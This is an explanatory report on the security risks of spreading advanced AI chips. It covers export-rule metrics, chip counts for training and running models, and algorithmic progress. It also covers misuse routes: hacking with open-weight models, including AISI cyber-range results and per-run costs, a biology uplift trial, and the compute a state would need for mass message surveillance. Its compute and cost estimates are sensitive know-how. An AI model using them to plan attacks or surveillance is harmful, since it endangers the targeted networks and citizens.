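# Security and safety risks of distributing advanced AI chips widely

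## What are advanced AI chips, and who has them?

Advanced AI chips are data-centre processors built for training and running large AI models. The best-known examples, the H100 and the B200, come from the American company Nvidia. Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei design chips for the same work. Nvidia's chips descend from the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed to draw images on screens. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) dates the present era of AI to around 2010 to 2012, when researchers began training models on GPUs. The computing power used for the leading models has grown steeply since then. Specialists often call this resource "compute", and it includes rented chips as well as owned ones.

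Governments now treat AI chips as strategic goods. In October 2022 the United States prohibited the sale of the most capable ones to Chinese organisations, and it has revised its rules several times since. Many other governments want chips in their own countries, for economic growth or to depend less on foreign suppliers. The consequences of distributing chips more widely are disputed. More people could become able to misuse powerful AI, and more developers could work without adequate precautions. There could also be more sites from which someone can steal a model or ship chips onward to a prohibited buyer.

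### What the chips do

A trained AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. To produce the output, a computer multiplies the input by the weights and adds up the results, many billions of times. An ordinary processor can do these calculations, but slowly. An AI chip does a very large number of them at once, and fast links let thousands of chips work on a single job.

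Training sets the weights. The computer runs data through the model, measures how far the output is from the correct one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. Engineers measure this work in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. The total grows with the number of weights and the amount of data. Work on a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest general capability of its day, typically involves tens of thousands of chips.

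Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller set of examples, to give it a new skill or change how it behaves. It takes far less computing power than the original training. Sastry and colleagues point out that changes requiring so little computing power can also make a model less safe.

Inference means running the finished model. A single answer takes very little computing power compared with a training run, but a popular service gives billions of answers, and Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that inference already used most of the world's AI computing power. The balance differs at companies that build frontier models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 for research and training and half for inference.

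Training produces a file of weights. Anyone with a copy and enough chips for inference can run the model without repeating the training. Some developers keep their models closed, storing the weights on their own or rented servers and selling access over the internet. Others release open-weight models, which anyone can download and the developer cannot recall. Thieves could also take a closed model's weights by hacking or with an insider's help. Running one copy takes comparatively little hardware, so an authority that can detect a large training run may not know who is running the trained model.

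### How US export law measures a chip

American export rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (peak multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second) × (bit length of the operation)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, a step that neural networks repeat over and over. The formula includes a factor of 2 because it counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. At 16 bits it runs half as fast, so the score is the same. Including bit length prevents a chip from scoring higher merely because it works with shorter, less precise numbers.

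The scores below come from National Law Review (2026), and the last column divides each of them by the score of the H100.

| Hardware | TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 1 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 1 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 B200 chips) | 2,592,000 | 164 |

The aggregate TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual TPPs. TPP does not account for memory or the speed of the links between chips, both of which affect performance in practice. For example, the H200 has the same TPP as the H100, although its memory is larger and faster.

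Researchers who estimate world totals use a similar measure, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* defines it as a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by that of an H100. Google's seventh-generation chip counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. This measure is also based on rated speed, and actual performance depends on the job.

### Who makes them

Making an advanced AI chip takes several companies. Nvidia designs its chips but doesn't manufacture them. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced AI chips, according to Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 as reported in La Nación's *Estos son los países que más albergan centros de datos*. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML builds these machines. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which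 sits in the same package as the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make this memory. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies the memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor as the bottlenecks on production in 2025.

Few firms control these steps because each is slow and expensive to learn. ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Even established producers cannot expand quickly, and newcomers have to match suppliers that are still improving. China's experience illustrates the difficulty. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output, measured in computing power, at less than 4% of Nvidia's, and projects that the share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot obtain foreign memory.

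Design is the least concentrated of these steps. Nvidia held over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs in the early 2020s. People still cite that figure, but it excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google's own chips now amount to almost 4 million H100-equivalents.

### Why governments look to chips

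AI depends mainly on data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power. Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power is the easiest of these to govern because of four properties. It is detectable, because large-scale AI needs thousands of chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a supplier can withhold chips from a buyer, whereas anyone who has a dataset or a set of model weights can easily share a copy. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their specifications. And its supply chain is concentrated, so rules that bind a handful of companies reach most of the market.

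That argument has held up unevenly. Concentration remains very high at every step after design, but excludability looks weaker than it did in 2024, because a supplier's refusal to sell does not always keep chips from a buyer. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's computing power.

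A further limit, which Sastry and colleagues acknowledge, is that the amount of computing power behind a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. Some specialised systems, including military ones, could pose serious risks while using little computing power, and controls on chips would barely affect them. They recommend excluding small-scale computing from such controls, partly to protect privacy.

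### Where the computing power is

The newest country figures date from October 2026. Epoch AI estimates from customs records and Chinese production data that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China (including chips made there), and about 18% in all other countries combined.

The American share rose from 60–63% in 2022–2024 to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI figures relayed by the investment newsletter Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which implies that the amount of computing power going to other countries roughly doubled in a year, even as their share fell from 28% to 22%. The amount probably matters more than the share for the risk of misuse or theft.

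Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies owned just over 5%.

The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, rent nearly all the chips they use from cloud companies. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 are 1.7 million H100-equivalents in use at OpenAI, 1.6 million at Google DeepMind, 1.2 million at Anthropic, 1.0 million at Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million at SpaceXAI. The ranges are wide, with Google DeepMind's running from 1.0 to 2.5 million. The five medians add up to about 6 million, less than a third of the world total of about 20 million. So most AI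 computing power is probably used for something other than building and serving frontier models, such as choosing which advertisements and posts people see.

Researchers have also counted which countries have any AI chips. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, distinguishes how much AI computing power is on a country's territory from the nationality of the data centres' owners and the nationality of the chip vendors. The paper identifies 225 cloud regions, or clusters of linked data centres, in the public listings of nine large cloud companies. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, 132 of these regions, in 33 countries, had AI chips, and 24 of those countries had chips suited to training. The Decoder puts the number of countries at 32. It also reports that American companies run 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, and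 that more than 150 nations have almost no AI computing power.

OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, which describes the same approach, explains that it records which types of chip are present at a location but not how many. A country with a few hundred chips therefore looks the same as one with a few hundred thousand. The approach also covers only public cloud services, so it misses private sites such as Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Epoch AI ranks as the largest AI data centre in the world. Counting data centres is an even worse way to compare countries' computing power. The Stanford figures in La Nación list 529 data centres in Germany and 449 in China, yet when Epoch AI compared the performance of known GPU clusters in May 2025, China had 15% of the world total and Germany played a marginal role.

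Epoch's estimates also have gaps. The ownership figures leave out smuggled chips. Adding the median smuggling estimate would raise China's share of ownership from 5% to about 8%, which may explain part of the gap with its 10% share by location. The figures also leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A sizeable minority of the world's chips falls under "other" owners whom nobody has identified in detail. Epoch also counts chips from when the vendor books the sale, which can be months before they are running. The shares for the United States and the largest companies are therefore fairly reliable, but the figures for smaller holders are uncertain, and wider distribution would increase the number of smaller holders.

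### Two kinds of proliferation

Proliferation can mean that more countries have chips on their territory, or that more users rent computing power on chips that stay where they are, which is known as remote access. The country that hosts the chips is often not the one whose companies use them. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has used about 36,000 advanced GPUs in Malaysia through a cloud partner, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order*. ByteDance gained the computing power without any chip entering China, and trade statistics record only the import of the chips into Malaysia. National Law Review describes this as a regional pattern, with Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand all rising among the top importers of AI chips while data centres there served Chinese customers, a practice that US regulators moved to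 restrict in November 2026.

Physical possession and rented access carry different risks. A government can apply its own law to chips on its territory and, in the extreme case, seize them. Someone on the site can also resell them. A customer who rents chips over a network can't seize or resell them, and the operator can cut off access at any time, provided it knows who the customer is and what the work is for. But rented access can reach a new customer without any hardware passing through customs.

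AI chips located outside the United States may still be under American control. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* examined 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment. Those companies are subject to both American law and the host country's. Even projects that governments launch to gain independence rely on American suppliers. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026), an index from a Washington research institute, finds Nvidia GPUs in 45% of the infrastructure projects it tracks.

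Both kinds of proliferation can be a means of benefit sharing. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to the economic and wider social gains from AI.

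## What can a given number of chips do?

Sixteen H100s can run an open-weight model with a trillion weights, whereas training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips running for months. Simple arithmetic is enough to estimate the chips and time each task takes, and therefore what someone who buys or rents chips could attempt.

### Training a model

The computing power that goes into a training run is:

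training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds

An H100 can do 989 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second on 16-bit numbers, counting each multiply-accumulate as two. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so 40% of this peak is a reasonable assumption for a well-run job. Over 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, one H100 would therefore do 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7,776,000, or about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The table gives the totals for four different numbers of chips and compares them with the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

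| H100s | FLOP in 90 days | Time to reach GPT-4's total |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (one server) | 2.5 × 10²² | 200 years |
| 758 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1,700 | 5.2 × 10²⁴ | 11 months |
| 50,000 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 12 days |

The two middle rows correspond to limits in US export rules. National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s are just enough to exceed the threshold in the November 2026 rule, and an earlier rule, since withdrawn, would have let one customer buy roughly 1,700 a year without a licence.

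Developers rarely publish how much compute they use for training, so outsiders estimate it. Epoch AI inferred 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from the model's benchmark scores, and describes its training as similar in scale to GPT-4's. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it used Anthropic's remark that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to estimate a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4, which it labels speculative, is 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the same as the bottom row of the table. As of July 2026, Epoch AI's largest estimate for a training run was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. Completing a run of that size in 90 days would take about 160,000 H100s.

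The leading developers now train models at far larger scales than GPT-4's. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) counts the runs a site could complete in a month, and expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 by the end of 2027. Training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP are becoming common. The first known one produced Grok-3 in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

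758 or 1,700 H100s are far too few to train a frontier model from scratch, but they may be enough to train a good model. The Chinese company DeepSeek used an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train V3.2-Exp, an open-weight model released in September 2025. Running at 40% of peak performance, 1,700 H100s could match that in a little over two months, and 758 could match it in about five months.

These figures are rough and could be too high or too low. They cover only the final training run, but a developer also needs chips for experiments and failed attempts. They also assume one well-connected cluster, since chips in scattered sites would spend more time waiting for data from each other. But some developers now use 8-bit numbers for part of the training, which doubles the speed, and newer chips are faster still.

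### Running and fine-tuning a model

Memory sets the minimum hardware for running a model, because the chips must hold all of its weights. A trillion weights at one byte (8 bits) each take up 1,000 gigabytes (GB). An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so a server with eight of them has 640 GB, which is too little. Two servers have 1,280 GB, which is enough for the weights and leaves 280 GB for the text the model is working on.

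Some open-weight models are larger than that. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. At 8 bits per weight, it needs 1,600 GB, or three H100 servers. Compressing the weights to 4 bits halves this to 800 GB, which fits on two servers, but usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Nvidia's newer GB300 has 288 GB per chip, so six of them can hold the 8-bit version.

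A larger cluster can serve more users or run more AI agents, which are models that use other software to carry out tasks over many steps. Nvidia has published results from a 2026 benchmark that measures how many agents a system can support at once. The test replays recorded coding tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and adds agents until the system becomes too slow. At the least demanding setting, the system must typically produce at least 30 tokens (about 22 English words) a second for each agent. Under that requirement, Nvidia reported 57.5 agents per chip for the GB300 and 1.4 for the H200.

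On those figures, 1,700 H200s could run about 2,400 coding agents at once, and 1,700 GB300s could run nearly 98,000. The actual difference between the chips is probably smaller. Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark, says that Nvidia tuned and submitted the GB300 configuration, while Artificial Analysis built the H200 configuration itself. An expert operator might get considerably more out of the H200.

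Even so, TPP is a poor guide to how much inference a cluster can do. The GB300 has only 3.4 times the TPP of the H200, but it supported 41 times as many agents. Three GB300 racks, with 216 chips, stay just under the November 2026 threshold and could run about 12,400 agents. The same threshold allows 757 H200s, which could run about 1,060. Memory and the links between chips account for part of this difference. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li 2026) includes both in a new index for Epoch AI. Using that index, Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power on 8-bit numbers grew 2.6-fold.

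Fine-tuning a model needs little more hardware than running it, if the developer uses an efficient method. As a rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per weight for each token of text. Fine-tuning a trillion-weight model on 100 million tokens therefore takes 6 × 10¹² × 10⁸ = 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which sixteen H100s at 40% of peak could do in about 26 hours. Many recent models need less computation because they use only a fraction of their weights for each token.

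Memory is the greater obstacle. Adjusting every weight takes about 16 bytes per weight in a common set-up, because the chips must also store the size of each adjustment and a record of earlier ones. For a trillion weights, that is 16,000 GB, or the memory of 200 H100s. Another method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers that modify their effect, so it needs only somewhat more memory than running the model.

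The next table puts the three tasks together. The training rows assume H100s at 40% of peak for 90 days.

| Task | Requirement | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Run a trillion-weight model | 1,000 GB | 16 H100s |
| Run DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 8 bits | 1,600 GB | 24 H100s or 6 GB300s |
| Fine-tune a trillion-weight model, extra numbers only | 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 16 H100s or somewhat more, for about a day |
| Fine-tune a trillion-weight model, all weights | 16,000 GB | 200 H100s |
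| Train DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,200 H100s |
| Train GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6,500 H100s |
| Train Claude Opus 4 (speculative) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 50,000 H100s |
| Train Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 160,000 H100s |

An owner of 758 H100s could therefore run dozens of copies of a trillion-weight model, or fine-tune it many times over.

### How fast the requirement for training falls

The training rows describe what developers used at the time. Better algorithms and data let later developers reach the same capability with less computing power. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and agree that it is fast, but their estimates of the rate differ by more than a factor of ten.

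Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then related capability to training with the equation:

C = k log F + b

C is the model's capability, and F is its training FLOP. The number k measures how much capability rises with computing power, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same C with F divided by exp(Δb/k).

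To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The training requirement therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This result depends heavily on k, which they estimated from only twelve models in three families. One family implies a factor of 4 and another a factor of 20, and the full range is from 1 (no progress) to 50. Using the models with the best algorithms and data, instead of the most capable ones, gave a central estimate of 9.

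*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, measures more directly how fast the computing power needed to reach a given score on an index of ten benchmarks fell between 2023 and 2025. For each score, it tracks the models that reached it with less computing power than any earlier model. The median decline across scores was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Taking other evidence into account, MIRI expected a decline of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% chance that the figure would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

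For example, MIRI found that Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, took about a tenth as much computing power to train as the company's Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, but performed better. If that pace continued for a year, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance would fall about 40-fold.

The two estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues estimated how much improvements in algorithms and data advance the most capable models, and they excluded models trained on the outputs of a stronger model, a practice called distillation. MIRI estimated how little compute others need to catch up once somebody has reached a given level, so it counted distillation as progress. Catching up matters more for proliferation, but a developer without access to a stronger model's outputs will catch up more slowly than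 MIRI's figures suggest.

Both estimates are also based on little data. At one score, MIRI's method gives an implausible annual improvement of 30,000-fold. Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp came out less than three months apart and both scored about 65 on the index, although Grok 4 used about 130 times as much computing power. Inefficient use of chips by xAI is a more plausible explanation for this gap than a 130-fold improvement in algorithms in that time. One critic of MIRI's analysis said xAI's earlier models were also trained inefficiently. The critic first suspected that a few such models explained the whole result, but withdrew the objection when MIRI reran the analysis without two of them and still found improvements of 16-fold and 44-fold.

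Benchmarks may exaggerate progress as well. Developers increasingly train for the tests, and the index that MIRI used includes tasks that nobody was training models to do in 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the estimates and gives a best guess of 10-fold progress a year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold.

Epoch AI also points out that some improvements increase efficiency more in large training runs than in small ones. In one experiment it cites, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Both runs were tiny by current standards, so the pattern may not hold at larger scales. If it does, a small developer with a few hundred chips would benefit less from new algorithms than the average rates imply.

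The choice of rate makes a large difference to how long a limit on chips keeps a capability out of reach. Suppose that a model takes 50,000 H100s to train today:

| Annual fall in requirement | Basis | H100s needed after two years | Time until 758 are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Older estimate, for 2012–2023 | 5,600 | 3.8 years |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 1,400 | 2.3 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 500 | 1.8 years |
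| 20-fold | MIRI's expectation | 125 | 1.4 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI's weighted average | 14 | 1 year |

These are extrapolations, and the bottom row is especially hard to believe over two years. But even at the slowest rate, the model would come within reach of 758 chips in under four years.

Somebody who keeps the same chips can train better models every year and still fall further behind the leaders. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies three annual growth factors: 1.5 for the computing power that a dollar buys, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for algorithms. The product is 11.25, which the paper rounds down to 10. Somebody with a fixed set of chips benefits only from the factor of 3 for algorithms.

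### Using more computing power for each answer

Developers and users can make a trained model more capable by spending more computing power at inference. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which lets them break a problem into parts, check their work and abandon an approach that fails. A user can also run the same model many times on one problem and keep the best answer. This works well when answers are easy to check, as with computer code, which the user can test by running it.

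Reasoning can improve a model's performance substantially. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 50 with reasoning and 41 without it on the index that MIRI used. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models did as well on science and mathematics tests as non-reasoning models with about ten times as much training. Part of that gain came from teaching the models to reason, and part from the longer answers.

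The extra steps cost money each time the model is used. The newer Qwen model in MIRI's comparison took a tenth as much training as its predecessor but was more expensive to use, because it wrote many more tokens per answer. MIRI considers such costs minor, since most tasks are cheap in absolute terms. The critic mentioned above replied that they matter for the hardest tasks models can now do, where an agent may work for a long time.

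All of this weakens rules that rely on training FLOP alone. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If reasoning is worth a factor of ten in training compute, a reasoning model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP can match a model without reasoning trained with 3 × 10²⁵ on some tests, yet fall below the threshold. Algorithmic progress also reduces the training compute needed for a given capability each year. Distillation weakens these rules further, because estimates of a distilled model's training FLOP usually leave out the larger model it was distilled from.

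A training threshold also does not restrict what people do with a finished model. They can use the same weights to answer one question on 16 chips or to run tens of thousands of agents on a large cluster. Limits on the total number of chips, such as the 758-chip threshold, do restrict use at the larger scale, but an owner well below the limit can still run and fine-tune the largest open-weight models.

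## Does wider access to chips make deliberate misuse more likely?

A company that runs a closed model over the internet can refuse a user's request, keep a record of it or close the user's account. The main argument linking chips to misuse is that people with their own chips escape this control.

Wider access to chips may make deliberate misuse more likely because someone with enough chips can run a model in private, using open or stolen weights. Sixteen H100s are enough for a model with a trillion weights. Anyone who holds the weights can also remove most of the safeguards that the developer trained into the model. With more chips, they can fine-tune the model for a harmful purpose or run thousands of copies at once. With tens of thousands of chips, they can train a new frontier model without an outside developer. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) concludes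 from similar reasoning that governments should keep track of every high-end AI chip and deny them to terrorists and small hostile states.

Each step is technically sound, but one more shipment of chips doesn't necessarily lead to more misuse, because would-be misusers have other options. They can use a commercial model and disguise their purpose. They can rent chips from a cloud company, which can cut them off but usually sees little of what they run. Or they can run a small open-weight model at home. A model with 30 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits each, takes up 15 GB, which fits on a high-end gaming graphics card. How much a shipment would add to these options depends on who the misuser is and how many chips the misuse requires.

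### Criminals and cyberattacks

Criminals already have free access to open-weight models that are fairly good at hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested two of the leading ones, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In July 2026, it estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that they trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months.

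AISI based the estimate on two kinds of test. The first was 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched a model five months older. The second was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as a closed model almost seven months older. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older that was not among the best even when it was new, so the 4-to-7-month range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek's model.

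Later results suggest that the lag is not shrinking steadily. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, also tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). According to TechInformed, Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But on 41 tasks involving Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never ran code of its own choosing, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20. A model that is a few months behind on average can therefore be much further behind on the hardest tasks.

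More computing power makes a given model better at hacking. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, far more than testers usually allow. Each doubling of the tokens raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and might solve 30% with 50 million, a gain of roughly 5 points per doubling. At that rate, reaching 35% would take around 100 million tokens.

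The extra tokens matter most for long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 2 hours to about 14. Nobody knows where the improvement stops. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that all ten models it examined on AISI's short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

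Tokens in these quantities are cheap. The table gives the cost of one run in each of two networks simulated by AISI. One is the 32-step network described above. The other, Zero Energy, is better defended, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find.

| Model | Network | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 (closed) | 32-step, 100 million tokens | $85 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 32-step, 100 million tokens | $46 |
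| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open-weight) | 32-step, 100 million tokens | $1.19 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (closed) | Zero Energy | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | Zero Energy | $429 |

The costs for the 32-step network assume the developers' advertised prices, and none of the first three models was certain to finish the attack. The Zero Energy figures are medians. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists reasons for caution: AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a wrongly configured router gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI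 nevertheless regards the result as a lower bound on what the two models can do.

A lack of chips therefore does not limit an ordinary criminal group. At GLM-5.2's price, a thousand 100-million-token runs would cost $46,000, and the group would not need to own any hardware. A lack of skill used to limit such groups, but the models increasingly supply it. If open-weight models continue to lag by as much as they have in the past, they will match the Astra models within about seven months of the Astra models' release, although Kimi K3's failure on the browser tasks suggests it could take longer.

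A shipment of chips would let a group misuse AI more privately and on a larger scale. A group with its own chips has no host that can log its activity or cut it off. Nvidia's benchmark results for the H200 suggest that 16 of those chips could run about 22 hacking agents at a time, if hacking agents place similar demands on the chips to coding agents. Running a thousand agents would take about 700 chips. A purchase of that size also requires a data centre and a large power supply, so chip controls are more likely to stop it than a smaller purchase.

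The Jakarta Post reports recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. It does not identify the models used, so it is unclear whether the attackers needed their own chips.

Wider access also helps defenders, who can use the same models to find and fix flaws before attackers reach them. Hendrycks and colleagues think that attackers still have the advantage against the systems that matter most, such as power and water. These systems often run old software that operators cannot easily update or shut down, and an attacker needs only one flaw that the operators have missed.

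### Terrorists and biological weapons

Hendrycks and colleagues point to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. They fear that a similar group guided by an AI model could make something far worse, such as an engineered virus.

Running a model to answer one group's questions takes very few chips. The group could use a commercial service whose safeguards had failed, or run a large open-weight model on sixteen rented H100s. The question is then how much the answers would help people who have never worked in a laboratory.

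The best evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. In the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus, and nobody taught them the methods. One group of 76 had the internet without AI, and the other 77 had the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

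The main outcome was success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759). More people in the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

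So few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 steps.

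The trial is relevant to chip access because the developers had switched off the models' safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests. The participants therefore had better help than they could have got by running an open-weight model on their own chips. If that help made little difference, more chips would not have helped novices much in 2025 either.

That conclusion may not hold for later models or for more skilled users. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing protocols and solving laboratory problems. Hong and colleagues suggest that this ability might not help beginners, because they often can't spot a wrong answer and ask a better question as an expert can. Someone with laboratory training might gain much more than the participants in their trial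 did. However, those participants were given a laboratory and materials, which a terrorist group would have to obtain.

Extra computing power probably helps less with biological misuse than with hacking. A hacking agent finds out at once whether an attack has worked and can try again, whereas a laboratory experiment may take days. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models on medical questions, where a model also cannot check its answer. Raising the token limit from 16,000 to 10 million improved scores by only 0.3 points. Biological misuse is limited by skill, materials and access to a laboratory, so one more shipment of chips probably adds almost nothing to the risk.

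### Repressive governments and surveillance

A government might use AI to read its citizens' messages and pick out critics. The number of chips this takes depends mainly on the size of the model. Reading text takes about two FLOP per weight for each token, a third of what training takes. Suppose that a country has 50 million people and its government wants to read 1,000 tokens, or about 730 words, from each of them every day. With a 30-billion-weight model, that takes:

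2 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10¹⁰) = 3 × 10²¹ FLOP a day

An H100 at 40% of its peak speed does about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, so about 90 H100s would be enough. A model that used a trillion weights for every token would need about 2,900. Analysing phone calls or video from street cameras would take more chips.

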